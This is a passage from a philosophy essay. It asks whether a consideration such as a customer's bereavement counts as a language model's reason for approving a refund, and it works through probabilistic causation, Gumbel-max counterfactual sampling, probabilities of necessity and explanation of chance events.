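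Lewis's chains account for reasons that lower the chance of an output, but they don't exclude reasons that raise the chance while playing no part in the particular run, since for him a large enough direct rise in probability is sufficient for causation. Menzies (1989), in *Probabilistic Causation and Causal Processes*, argued that cases of preemption, in which one potential cause cuts off another, show that causation normally requires an unbroken process. As Dowe describes the proposal, for any moments we choose between cause and effect, there must be events at those moments that form a chain in which each depends on the one before. When the model's reasoning uses only the receipt and the date, no step depends on the bereavement, so the chain breaks.

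Dowe objects that both accounts fail if nothing happens between cause and effect. He imagines that time is discrete and that an atom decays at the next instant after it forms. This is hypothetical for atoms, but a model does write in discrete steps. If it answers with a single token, there is no written step between the prompt and the answer.

Dowe thinks that chance-lowering causes arise when an event opens one path to an effect and closes a more probable one. His example is the radioactive decay of lead-210. It almost always turns into bismuth-210, which then has about a 5 in 10 million chance of turning into thallium-206. Very rarely it turns into mercury-206, which always becomes thallium. The decay into bismuth therefore slightly lowers the chance of producing thallium, from 5.18 to 5.0 in 10 million. But if an atom goes from lead to bismuth to thallium, the decay into bismuth helped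 to produce the thallium. Dowe's remedy is to count only the chance that an event gives its effect along the path the process actually took. He offers this as the best version of a programme he does not accept. Along the path through the damage policy, the customer's remark about the kettle gives approval a chance of 0.20, compared with zero without it.

Beebee argues that this remedy applies too widely. To ignore the better path, we have to imagine a world in which it was never available, and with enough imagination we can do this for any chance-lowering event. The weedkiller would then be a cause of the plant's health. She prefers to say that such events only hinder the outcome, and that the intuition that they can cause it is mistaken. For the kettle, this would mean that the 200 approvals under the damage policy happened in spite of the damage, which is hard to accept when the damage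 is the ground for them.

### Fenton-Glynn's test

Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, adapts a definition of causation that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl devised for deterministic systems. One example contains both a factor that raises the chance of the outcome without helping to cause it and a cause that lowers the chance. Corleone orders Sonny to shoot a police chief, and Barzini gives Turk the same order. Sonny gets there first. He has a 90% chance of shooting and, if he shoots, a 50% chance of killing the chief. Turk can shoot only if Sonny does not, because even a miss would send the chief to safety. In that case, Turk has a 90% chance of shooting and, if he shoots, a 90% chance of killing the chief. In the example, Sonny does shoot, and he kills the chief.

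With both orders, the chance of death was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.531. Without Corleone's order it would have been 0.81, so his order caused the death even though it made the death less likely. Without Barzini's order it would have been 0.45, so his order made the death more likely but did not cause it.

Fenton-Glynn's test for whether $X=x$, as opposed to $x'$, caused $Y=y$ has four steps:

1. List the other variables that matter, and sort them into those on the route from $X$ to $Y$ (call them $Z$) and those off it ($W$).
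2. Hold the variables in $W$ fixed at some set of values $w'$.
3. Ask whether $y$ is more probable with $x$ than with $x'$.
4. Set any or all of the variables in $Z$ to the values they actually took, and check that $y$ is still more probable than it would have been with $x'$.

In symbols, there must be some way of carrying out the first two steps such that, for every subset $Z'$ of $Z$, including the empty one,

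$$P(y \mid do(x, w', Z'=z^*)) > P(y \mid do(x', w'))$$

where $z^*$ stands for the actual values. The third step finds a route that could have produced the effect. The fourth checks that the route ran to completion.

To test Corleone's order, we hold fixed that Barzini gave his order and Turk did not shoot. The chance of death is then 0.45 with Corleone's order and about 0 without it. If we add that Sonny shot, the chance with the order rises to 0.5, which is still above 0, so the order passes. Barzini's order makes a difference if we suppose that Sonny did not shoot, since the chance of death is then 0.81 with it and about 0 without it. But when we add the fact that Turk did not shoot, the chance with the order falls to about 0, so the order fails.

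To apply this to the refund requests, we assume that the model's answer depends only on its reasoning text, not directly on the prompt, and that the model never approves a refund unless it has applied the ordinary rules or the damage policy. For the bereavement, the step on the route is whether the model reasons from it, and there is nothing off the route to hold fixed. For the kettle, the step on the route is applying the damage policy, and we hold fixed that the model did not apply the ordinary rules.

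| Approving run | Chance with the consideration | Chance once the actual step is added | Chance without the consideration | Cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned from the bereavement | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Looked only at receipt and date | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 | No |
| Applied the damage policy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| Applied the ordinary rules | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | No |

The test gives the intuitive answer in all four cases. Holding fixed the fact that the ordinary rules applied would not change the answer in the last case, because approval would then be 90% likely with or without the remark.

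Setting the steps to their *actual* values is essential. Charles Twardy and Kevin Korb proposed a similar account that instead restores the usual probabilities of the intermediate steps. Fenton-Glynn objects with a version of the story in which neither man happens to shoot and the chief dies of an unrelated heart attack. On Twardy and Korb's account, Corleone's order is still relevant to the death. Their account would make the same mistake about the bereavement. If we restore its 30% chance of entering the reasoning, the chance of approval is 0.72 again, and the 420 idle runs count as cases where the bereavement mattered.

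The test also answers Beebee's worry about the weedkiller, at least for models. Suppose that a customer insults the company, and that the approval rates are the same as in the kettle case. Without the insult, the model approves 90% of the time. With it, 40% of runs dwell on the insult and approve only half the time, and the rest approve 90% of the time. But here every approval rests on the ordinary rules. If we hold fixed that the model applied them, the insult lowers the chance of approval from 0.90 to 0.74. If we hold fixed that it did not, the chance is zero with or without the insult, because nothing else supports an approval. So the insult was never a cause of approval, whereas the damage sometimes was, even though the approval rates are the same in both cases.

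The result depends on how we choose the variables. If a single variable records which of the two policies the model applied, the damaged kettle fails the test, because the remark lowers the chance from 0.90 to 0.74 while the policy is free to vary but makes no difference once we fix it. Fenton-Glynn therefore counts something as a cause if it passes in at least one suitable set of variables. Among other things, the variables in a suitable set must not be logically tied to one another, and adding further variables must not overturn the result. Treating the two policies separately seems legitimate, because a model can apply both or neither. It would be harder to defend if the choice between them came down to one token.

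### When the routes do not differ

The process view is most convincing when something in the run shows which route operated, but sometimes nothing does. Hitchcock illustrates this with two lottery cases. In the first, Maria and Lucinda each buy a ticket and agree to share any prize. Maria's ticket wins, so her dollar bought the winning ticket. In the second, Desmond and James pool their dollars to buy two tickets in both names. One wins, and there is no fact about whose dollar bought it.

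Some physical cases resemble the second lottery. In one of Hitchcock's, a device emits photons polarised at an angle that a filter blocks completely. Juan and Jennifer push the device at the same time, and each push turns it by 30 degrees. A photon now has a 75% chance of getting through, and one does. It would be misguided to ask whether Juan's push or Jennifer's got it through. Both contributed to the chance, and the rest was luck. Paul Humphreys, an American philosopher of science, thought that all undetermined causation works like this. Once the causes have fixed the chance, he wrote, "nothing else causal happens".

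That is the best reply a defender of the probability-raising view has, and it seems right for some cases. When the model replies with a single token, a receipt and a bereavement both add to the logit gap, and the program then draws once. This is like the case of Juan and Jennifer. The reply fails as a general claim about causation, because something else causal happens in the gunmen case, where one bullet hits the vase and the other misses. Lewis's argument against hidden facts does not help the defender there, because it concerned what would have happened without the cause, while whether a bullet hit the vase, or whether a model took up the bereavement, is a fact about what did happen.

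Hitchcock does not think either picture covers every case. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, is more sceptical. For outcomes that earlier conditions determine, he favours an approach close to Fenton-Glynn's and asks whether the outcome depends on the cause when we hold fixed what lies off the path. For undetermined outcomes, he is not sure there are facts of the matter, and suspects that once we understand what happened, we may just have to choose a convenient way of speaking. That could be true of borderline cases, but a company that wanted to know whether its model was granting refunds out of compassion would still learn something from separating the 300 approvals from the 420.

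### What a route is in a language model

The bereavement can influence the model's answer directly, even if the written chain of thought never mentions it, because the prompt is still part of the input when the model produces its answer. The examples so far have left out this route by assuming that the answer depends only on the chain of thought.

Suppose the model approves 65% of the time, not 60%, in runs where its reasoning considers only the receipt and the date. If we hold that reasoning fixed, the bereavement now raises the chance of approval from 0.60 to 0.65, so it passes Fenton-Glynn's test in those runs too, although their text never mentions it. Conversely, a model might write two sympathetic paragraphs about the death and still approve exactly as often as it would have without them, in which case the bereavement is idle in the runs that discuss it.

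The text a model writes is evidence of how it reached its answer, but the evidence isn't conclusive. To find out whether a passage affected the answer, an experimenter has to change the passage directly and see whether the answer changes, just as one would move a barometer's needle by hand to test whether it affects the weather.

The alternative is to look for the route in the network's internal computation. Apart from small arithmetical variations between servers, two runs from the same prompt are internally identical until the program draws different tokens. If the model answers with a single token, every approval therefore has the same internal history, and Fenton-Glynn's test gives the same result for all 800 approvals in the original refund case. Since the bereavement raised the chance of approval, that result agrees with the probability-raising view.

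The internal route still matters for a different question, whether the bereavement raised the chance through its meaning or only by making the request longer. A researcher who can overwrite the network's internal values could in principle apply the same test to them by holding some fixed and letting others vary. But Fenton-Glynn requires variables to stand for reasonably natural states of affairs. "The model applied the damage policy" seems to qualify. It is much less clear which of a network's many internal numbers, or combinations of them, would qualify, and different choices could give different verdicts.

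None of this would show which 200 of the 800 single-token approvals the bereavement made possible, because only the random numbers used in sampling could show that.

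## Whether there is a fact about what the same run would have produced

The customer who mentioned her bereavement got her refund. Of a thousand requests like hers, the model approves about 800, and it would approve about 600 with the mention deleted. This difference may not mean that 200 of the 800 customers owe their refunds to the mention, because there may be no fact about whether the same run would have approved a given request without it.

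Computer scientists have proposed two ways to answer this question. The same-noise counterfactual is what the model would have produced if the prompt had been different but the random numbers used in sampling had been the same. The fresh-draw counterfactual is what the model might have produced if the prompt had been different, and an experimenter finds it by sampling again from the changed prompt. The two give different probabilities in the refund case because their proponents disagree about whether the question has a definite answer for a single run.

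### Keeping the random numbers

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example in which a user asks a model for its favourite colour and it answers blue, the colour of the sea. How would the reply have continued if the model had picked purple? An experimenter can swap the word and let the model carry on, but in the paper's illustration the model then thanks the user for asking, because the sampler is using new random numbers. When the sampler behaves exactly as it did the first time, the reply goes on to mention lavender.

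A program can turn random numbers into tokens in many ways, so "exactly as it did the first time" has no meaning until somebody specifies the method. Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick. The program draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t \,(z_t + u_t)$$

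Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, already divided by the temperature, and $u_t$ is its noise, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, in which a number falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-\exp(-x))$. With this noise, the program chooses each token with exactly its softmax probability. With two options, for example, the difference between two independent Gumbel numbers falls below $d$ with probability $1/(1+\exp(-d))$, which is the formula for the probability of approval. Nobody could tell from the outputs alone that the program samples this way.

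The trick separates the logits from the sampling noise. Only the logits depend on the prompt, so an experimenter can change the prompt, compute new logits and add the old noise. In the refund case, let *refuse* have a logit of 0, and *approve* a logit of 1.4 with the mention and 0.4 without it. Suppose the noise was 0.3 for *approve* and 1.2 for *refuse*. With the mention, *approve* totals 1.7 and *refuse* 1.2, so the model approves. Without it, *approve* totals only 0.7, so the model refuses. This customer got her refund because of the mention. Had the noise been 0.9 and 0.2, the model would have approved either way. The mention makes the difference only when the noise for *refuse* exceeds the noise for *approve* by between 0.4 and 1.4, which happens in about 20% of runs, or a quarter of those approved with the mention.

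### Working back from an output

Companies rarely keep the random noise used to sample a reply. Chatzi and colleagues suggest storing the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerating the noise when needed. In PyTorch, a common software library, the state takes about sixteen integers. If neither the noise nor the state was stored, an investigator has to infer the noise from the reply.

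Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, show how. An approval rules out every combination of noise in which refusal had the higher total. Their algorithm samples from the combinations that remain, in three steps:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is 1.62 for the request with the mention.
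2. Draw each losing token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and cut off at the winning total.
3. Subtract the logits, which leaves the noise.

Many combinations of noise could have produced the same approval, so repeating the procedure gives varying answers. For the bereaved customer, about one repetition in four ends in refusal when the mention of the bereavement is removed. Under the same-noise view, the probability of necessity is 0.25. This is the probability that the model would not have made the choice without the consideration, given that the consideration was present and the model made the choice.

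Ravfogel and colleagues also tried the method on real text. They used a version of GPT2-XL whose parameters they had edited so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed the museum in Paris, inferred the noise behind each, and regenerated them with the edited model. The new versions mentioned Rome in 54.6% of cases and still mentioned Paris in 45.4%, so an edit that shifted the probabilities left the museum's location unchanged in nearly half of the individual outputs.

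### Counterfactual stability

The figure of 0.25 depends on a property of the Gumbel-max trick called counterfactual stability. Oberst and Sontag (2019) named it in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, where they wanted to know whether particular patients would have fared differently if an algorithm had chosen their treatment. Under counterfactual stability, a run that produced A would have produced B instead only if the change multiplied B's probability by a larger factor than A's. Deleting the bereavement multiplies the probability of approval by 0.75 and that of refusal by 2, so some approvals can turn into refusals, but no refusal can turn into an approval.

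Oberst and Sontag prove that, with two options, stability implies monotonicity, the assumption that a factor which makes an outcome more likely overall never prevents it in an individual case. In medicine, monotonicity can only be assumed, because nobody can give the same patient both treatments at the same moment. For a language model, whether it holds depends partly on how the sampler is built, and a Gumbel-max sampler makes it hold.

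Other samplers do not have the property. Aboulalaâ's dart, thrown at a line divided into one piece per token, would also work as noise, since we can leave the dart where it landed and redraw the pieces. But Oberst and Sontag show that the answer then depends on the order of the pieces. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and a change makes them 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Outcome two occurred, so the dart landed between 0.25 and 0.50. With the pieces in numerical order, that stretch now belongs to outcome three. If three and four swap places, it belongs to outcome four. Switching from outcome two to outcome three would be strange in any case, because the change made three less likely and left two as likely as before.

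The Gumbel-max trick does not depend on the order of the tokens, which is an advantage. Ravfogel and colleagues add that it fits a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In that model, a chooser adds independent random errors to the values of the options and takes the highest. With more than two options, only Gumbel errors make Thurstone's model agree with softmax. They call this argument "an appeal to precedent". It is a good reason for researchers to settle on one convention, but it is not evidence that any particular company's software follows it.

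### Replies of more than one token

In a longer reply, each set of random numbers is tied to a position, so the twentieth set always helps to pick the twentieth token. Suppose the refund model reasons in writing, and its reasoning is thirty tokens shorter without the bereavement. The decision then comes at an earlier position and depends on different noise from the noise that originally helped to pick *approve*. Chatzi and colleagues give an example of how far two runs can drift apart. In the original story, a captain called Lyra searches for a golden island and ends up having lost everyone she loves. With the captain renamed Maeve and the noise unchanged, the story opens almost word for word the same but ends with Maeve in the arms of her lost sailor. If a model states its decision at the end of a long chain of thought, reusing the noise may be little more informative about that decision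 than drawing fresh noise.

Keeping the sampling noise fixed can also preserve the wrong feature of a choice. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) imagine a text adventure in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, hiding. If the model meets a lion instead, and option 2 is now to face the animal, the same noise still makes option 2 more likely, although the model's choice with the bear was cautious. They propose inferring the noise at the level of meaning. A classifier sorts actions into groups such as cautious and courageous, and the method makes the observed group, rather than the observed token, more likely in the altered scene. In their tests on a choice-based game, short biographies and Reddit comments, this kept the meaning of the original more consistently than token-level noise did.

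That seems the right level for a choice, since a decision to give a refund is the same decision however it is worded. But someone has to define the groups, and Pona and colleagues warn that they can be too coarse or too fine. The answer about the same run can depend on the grouping.

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies the method to agents, modeling separate noise in the agent's actions, the environment's response and the agent's final report. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of students' writing, includes a setting for how strongly the recorded noise counts. An adjustable strength suits a writing tool meant to produce text that resembles the original, but if the aim were to discover what the run would have done, only one setting would be right.

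### Beckers's fresh draw

In 2025 the same-noise approach met a systematic reply. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that a language model is by design something that draws its tokens at random, and that we should represent it that way (he counts a model at different sampling settings as a different model). In a nondeterministic causal model, the causes of a variable fix only a probability for it, and no hidden noise settles the rest. To find out what the model might have produced from a different prompt, we simply run it on that prompt. In symbols, with $x$ and $y$ for the actual prompt and output and asterisks for the counterfactual ones,

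$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

The output that the model actually gave has dropped out of the right-hand side.

His proof starts from the rule that if certain causes in fact produced an effect, they produce the same effect in any counterfactual situation where they are all exactly the same. If any of the causes differ, we go back to the ordinary probabilities. In a language model, every new token depends on all the tokens before it, including the whole prompt. Changing one word of the prompt therefore changes the causes of every token in the reply, so we can infer nothing from the actual run about the new reply. If a system had a shorter memory, so that the refund decision depended only on the reasoning text, a counterfactual run that wrote the same reasoning would have to reach the same decision.

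Beckers gives a small example of what goes wrong if we posit hidden noise instead, with one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no output. The following figures fit its structure. Suppose a model approves 20% of requests that contain a certain remark and 30% of the same requests without it. Two accounts of the noise fit these probabilities. In the first, 20% of draws lead to approval only with the remark, 30% only without it, and 50% never. A request that contained the remark and was approved would then certainly have been refused without it. In the second, 20% of draws lead to approval in either case, 10% only without the remark, and 70% never. The same request would then certainly have been approved anyway. Because both accounts give the same output probabilities, we could not distinguish them by resampling, however many samples we drew. Beckers concludes that the probabilities place no limit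 on the counterfactual. That is too strong as a general claim, because the first account is possible only if the two approval probabilities add up to no more than one. In the refund case they add up to 1.4.

For the bereaved customer, the model refuses 40% of the time without the mention, so the fresh-draw probability of necessity is 0.40.

Beckers also objects that the Gumbel-max trick assumes more than stability. In an example with three possible answers, the actual probabilities are 30%, 40% and 30%, and the model gives the second answer. The changed prompt rules that answer out and makes the other two 40% and 60% likely. Stability allows either, but the Gumbel-max trick gives them probabilities of 35% and 65%, and he sees nothing in the observed output to justify the shift from 40% and 60%. Other samplers that satisfy stability can give different figures.

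### What the output probabilities allow

Someone who knows only that the model approves 80% of the time with the mention and 60% without it can still say something about the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the limits. Assume for the moment that every draw has a definite result for each prompt. Draws then fall into four classes. Let $a$ be the share that lead to approval either way, $b$ the share that do so only with the mention, $c$ only without it, and $n$ neither way. The known probabilities require

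$$a+b=0.80,\qquad a+c=0.60,\qquad a+b+c+n=1$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $b = 0.20 + c$. Since $c$ cannot be negative, $b$ is at least 0.20. The first and third equations give $c + n = 0.20$, so $c$ is at most 0.20 and $b$ at most 0.40. The probability of necessity is the share of approvals that need the mention, $b/(a+b)$, so it lies between 0.20/0.80 and 0.40/0.80, which is between 0.25 and 0.50. With $A$ for approval and $R$ for the mention, Tian and Pearl's general formula is

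$$\frac{\max[0,\;P(A\mid R)-P(A\mid \text{not-}R)]}{P(A\mid R)} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min[P(A\mid R),\;P(\text{not-}A\mid \text{not-}R)]}{P(A\mid R)}$$

It holds when nothing influences both the presence of the mention and the outcome, and an experimenter who sets the prompt guarantees that.

| Per 1,000 draws | Approves either way | Only with the mention | Only without it | Refuses either way | Probability of necessity |
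|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise | 600 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Fresh draw | 480 | 320 | 120 | 80 | 0.40 |
| Upper limit | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 0.50 |

The fresh-draw row counts pairs of independent runs, one with each prompt. Beckers would deny that a single run belongs to any of these classes. A sampler would produce the bottom row if it put approval at the left end of the dart's line for requests that mention a death and at the right end for all others. No engineer would build this sampler on purpose, but its outputs would look normal.

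Tian and Pearl show that monotonicity removes the third class and leaves a single value, the lower limit. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the range. Here the only missing knowledge is how the sampler works, and anyone who can read its code can find the exact value.

### What the figures mean for the reason

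A value of 0.25 means that one approval in four depended on the mention. When there are two options and the consideration raises the probability of the choice, the same-noise answer is always the lowest value the probabilities allow. Beckers thinks this bias towards the actual output is useful for some purposes but unhelpful for explanation, where we look for small changes to the prompt that would have led to a different output.

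A bigger problem is that a consideration can move a model without being decisive. Holding the noise fixed gives the sampled model one answer per prompt, so the flip test can be used again, but it still misses considerations that weren't decisive. In the earlier example, two considerations each add 3 to the log-odds of approval, starting from even odds. In about 50% of the approvals, the noise would have produced approval with neither consideration present. In about 45%, either consideration would have been enough without the other, so removing just one changes nothing. Removing one changes the outcome in under 5%. By the same-noise test, then, neither consideration was the reason in about 95% of approvals, although both raised the log-odds by 3 every time.

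When a committee passes a motion by seven votes to two, each of the seven votes counts, although none is decisive. Similarly, mentioning the bereavement adds as much to the logit gap in the 600 approvals that do not depend on it as in the 200 that do. The probability of necessity measures how often the mention was decisive. We need a further argument to treat this probability as a measure of whether the mention was a reason at all.

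The fresh-draw figure has a different fault, because it ignores how often the model approves with the mention. The 0.40 is just the chance of refusal without it. The figure would still be 0.40 if the mention had no effect on the 60% approval rate, or even if it halved that rate. To learn whether the mention helped, we have to compare the 40% chance of refusal without it to the 20% chance with it, which is the probability-raising view again.

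Trivial changes make this worse. Suppose an approved customer's request contains a double space, and deleting the extra space leaves the approval rate at exactly 80%. A fresh draw implies a 20% chance that she would have been refused if she had typed one space. If the prompt does not change at all, Beckers's own rule keeps the actual output with certainty, so the chance of refusal jumps from 0 to 20% because of a space that has no effect on the approval rate. Beckers gives a starker example, in which a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and the change to the prompt does not affect the probabilities. Stability implies that the model would have picked the same number, while on a fresh draw it would almost certainly have picked another. Beckers regards the fresh-draw result as the neutral one. The same-noise answer looks like a better guide to what the changed words did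 here, because they did nothing.

### Seeds and real chances

Beckers's argument is strongest if the draw is truly random, but ordinary software draws pseudorandom numbers, and a starting value, the seed, determines them all. The program might take the seed from the clock or from a value written into the code. Once the seed, prompt and settings are fixed, the reply is too, for practical purposes. Beckers says his method is for probabilities that reflect real indeterminism, and that the older framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl is for probabilities that reflect our ignorance of a deterministic process. Taken literally, this means a model running on a deterministic computer belongs in Pearl's framework.

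Beckers accepts this but argues that the literal reading is the wrong one. Suppose the program takes its seed from the time of execution, and somebody ran a prompt on Tuesday. On the literal reading, the most likely output for a different prompt could change completely if we also suppose that the run had happened on Wednesday. The day has nothing to do with the question, so an answer that varies with it is not much use. He points out that computer scientists already describe programs that use random numbers by their probability distributions, leaving out how the machine generates the numbers.

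This is a good reason to ignore the seed when the question is about the model, but it is less convincing when the question is about one run, because that run did have a seed. Similarly, wind might have carried a bullet past a vase on Wednesday, but we don't conclude from this that there is no fact about Tuesday's shot.

Even with a fixed seed, whether the bereavement was decisive for a customer can depend on how the vocabulary was numbered. Suppose the generator returned 0.71 for the bereaved customer, and the program goes through the tokens in a fixed order and stops when their combined probability exceeds that number. If *approve* comes first, it covers everything below 0.80 with the mention and everything below 0.60 without it, so she would have been refused without the mention. If *refuse* comes first, it covers everything below 0.20 with the mention and everything below 0.40 without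 it, so she would have got her refund either way. With only two options, the order doesn't change the overall rate of 0.25, but it does change which customers make up that quarter. There can be a fact about what the software would have produced under a given numbering, but it is strange for a motivating reason to depend on that numbering.

There are practical obstacles too. Chatzi and colleagues point out that reusing a seed is not enough when the two inputs and outputs do not line up token for token, because the random numbers are applied to the wrong tokens. If the seed comes from the clock, a customer who left out the sentence about her bereavement would probably have sent the request a few seconds earlier and got a different seed.

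A company could replace the formula with a device that counts radioactive decays, and its customers would notice no difference. Lewis's resistance to hidden facts would then apply in full. In *Postscripts to "Causation"* he calls the idea that a chancy effect either definitely would or definitely would not have occurred without its cause "a metaphysical burden quite out of proportion to its intuitive appeal". If the device produces its number after the request arrives, then on his view we do not hold that number fixed when we imagine a different request, and we can say only that approval would have had a 60% chance. If the device had produced the number the night before and the program had stored it, we would hold the number fixed as part of the history, and there would be a fact about what the run would have produced. It is hard to believe that the model's *reasons* differ between these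 two set-ups.

Denying that there is a fact about what the same run would have produced would make many everyday claims about what would have happened untrue. If we can't say that a refund *would* have happened because it had some chance of not happening, the same applies to almost everything else, since most events have some small chance of going otherwise. Beckers avoids part of this problem by asking what the model *might* have produced and assigning a probability to each possibility.

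How much this matters depends on the size of the shift. For Lewis's chances of 88% and 3%, Tian and Pearl's formula puts the probability of necessity between about 0.97 and 1, so someone who believes in hidden facts and someone who draws again will reach nearly the same figure. For the bereavement, the range is 0.25 to 0.50, and choosing a figure within it requires taking a side between them.

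## Whether a random draw can be a choice made for a reason

A random number determined whether the bereaved customer got her refund, and a random number does not count for or against anything. There are two ways to conclude from this that her bereavement was not the reason for her refund. On the distribution view, reasons explain why approval had a probability of 80%, but only chance explains why the model approved this time. The stronger no-choice view is that a sampled output is not a choice, so it cannot have a motivating reason.

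### Explaining a chance event

The distribution view takes one side in an older dispute about whether chance events can be explained. Carl Hempel thought that a statistical explanation shows that an event was to be expected, so it has to make the event highly probable. Mellor (1976) similarly held that smoking does not explain a smoker's cancer well if the probability of cancer, given that he smoked, is below one half. For Mellor, raising an event's probability matters only because it helps to make that probability high. On this account, the mention of the bereavement could help to explain the approval, which had a probability of 80%. But if the mention had raised the probability from 10% to 40%, it would not explain the approval well, despite quadrupling its chance.

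Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, uses a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one to argue that we can explain improbable outcomes. It would be odd if we could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black, when the same mechanism produces both results. The wheel also has to stop at some particular red stop, and each has a probability of only 1%. Likewise, an approval has to come in some particular words, and almost any wording is improbable. Salmon reports the philosopher Alberto Coffa's contrast between Hempel's explanations, which show that we could have expected an event, and explanations that cite objective probabilities. The second kind can work even when the probabilities are low.

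Railton quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who came close to the distribution view. Jeffrey wrote that for chance events, except those that are practically certain, "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". It consists of saying that the process is random and giving the law it follows. On this view, once we know how the refund model arrives at 80%, there is nothing left to learn about why it approved this request.

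Railton thinks we can explain the event too. His example is the decay of a uranium-238 nucleus. These nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that a given one decays in any short interval is tiny. His explanation derives this probability from the theory of how particles escape from a nucleus, applies it to this nucleus, and adds in parentheses that the nucleus did decay. Without that note, we would have explained only why the decay had that probability. He says the full account explains the decay "to the hilt", and that anyone who wants more is refusing to accept that the decay happened by chance. The refund case has the same form. The network and the sampling formula give requests like this one an 80% probability of approval, the customer sent such a request, and the model approved it.

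Uranium-238 emits particles at two energies, 23% of them at the lower and 77% at the higher. He notes that explaining why a nucleus decayed does not explain the energy of the particle it emitted. In the same way, the bereavement can help explain why the customer got an approval without explaining why the reply began "Your refund is on its way". This is another reason to ask about choices rather than strings of tokens.

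On Railton's account, however, the bereavement is also part of the explanation of a refusal, because it is one of the facts that set the chance of refusal at 20%. But the bereavement was not the model's reason for refusing, so a fact can be part of Railton's explanation of an output without being a reason for it.

Lewis agreed that we can explain chance events, but denied that we can explain why one happened rather than not. We can answer "Why did the model approve?" with information about what caused the approval, including the bereavement. To answer "Why did it approve rather than refuse?", we need something in the history of the approval that would have been missing from the history of a refusal. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis gives the example that he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains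 doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, because it would also have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. A single-token approval has no such distinguishing feature in its history, so a refused customer whose request was word for word the same can only be told that it was chance.

If the model reasons in writing, we can sometimes answer even that question. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 runs reason from the bereavement and all of them approve, while the 280 refusals all come from runs that consider only the receipt and the date. A run that reasoned from the bereavement therefore has a different history from every refusal. Whether a run takes up the bereavement is still a matter of chance.

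Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, replies to Lewis that even a chance event with a proper explanation still happens, in one sense, for no reason. This seems right if a reason has to settle the outcome, but ordinary motivating reasons don't have to. Lewis remarks that people who believe chance is everywhere explain events as readily as determinists do. If chance in the outcome ruled out explaining a single act by its reasons, we could say why Alice lied only if her choice was determined.

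Railton's account also requires real indeterminism, which software with seeded random numbers lacks. This does not help the distribution view, because if the seed determines the outcome, the approval can be explained in the ordinary way by the network, the number drawn and the request, including the bereavement.

The distribution view is most convincing when somebody holds a lottery on purpose. Suppose a housing office hands out lottery tickets according to need, and a family with 80 of the 100 tickets wins a flat. The office gave the family 80 tickets because of their need, and it gave them the flat because they won. These are two separate acts. The refund model performs only one act, since it has an 80% chance of approving but does not choose that chance and then abide by the draw. A motivating reason is a reason for an act, and having a probability is not an act, so reasons that explained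 only the distribution would not be motivating reasons. Anyone who holds the distribution view must therefore either grant that the reasons also explain the single output or accept the no-choice view.

### The rollback argument

The best-known argument for treating undetermined choices as mere chance comes from the debate about free will. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen published it in 2000, and the Alice of Schlosser's example comes from there. The state of the world just before Alice's choice does not settle whether she will lie. Suppose that God returns the universe to that moment and lets events run again, and that he does this a thousand times. Alice will lie in some of the replays and tell the truth in others. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets out the argument in three premises:

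1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, then the more often God replays it, the more likely it becomes that the share of lies settles on some definite number.
2. If the share settles on a definite number, then lying had that number as its objective probability before she chose, on the actual occasion too.
3. If an act has a definite objective probability at a given time, it cannot be a free act at that time.

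It follows that if Alice's choice is undetermined, she does not choose freely, whatever she does.

In support of the first premise, Buchak imagines that Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000. We would then be confident that the share was settling at about 30%. For the second premise, the natural explanation of such a stable share is that she has a 30% chance of lying each time. Speaks (2009), in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*, explains why the original choice would be random too. Suppose we have watched thousands of replays and number 5,087 is about to start. It seems random whether Alice will lie in it. If it is, her original choice was also random, since both begin from exactly the same state and God's later decision to replay the scene cannot have made the original choice random.

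The third premise rests mostly on intuition. Van Inwagen says that if we knew beforehand that Alice had an even chance of telling the truth, we could only regard ourselves as fortunate when she did. The outcome would be like a coin toss, and nobody controls how a coin lands.

Buchak objects to the first premise. Van Inwagen expects the share to settle because of the law of large numbers, by which the share of successes over many independent trials tends towards the probability of success. The law applies only if each trial has the same definite probability, and the argument was meant to show that Alice's lying has one. Without that assumption, she could lie once, tell the truth the next 9 times, lie the next 90 times, tell the truth the next 900 times, and so on. The share of lies would then be 10% after 10 replays, 91% after 100, about 9% after 1,000 and about 91% after 10,000, and it would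 never settle. Buchak concludes that someone can accept that free acts have no definite probability beforehand and still believe that some undetermined acts are free.

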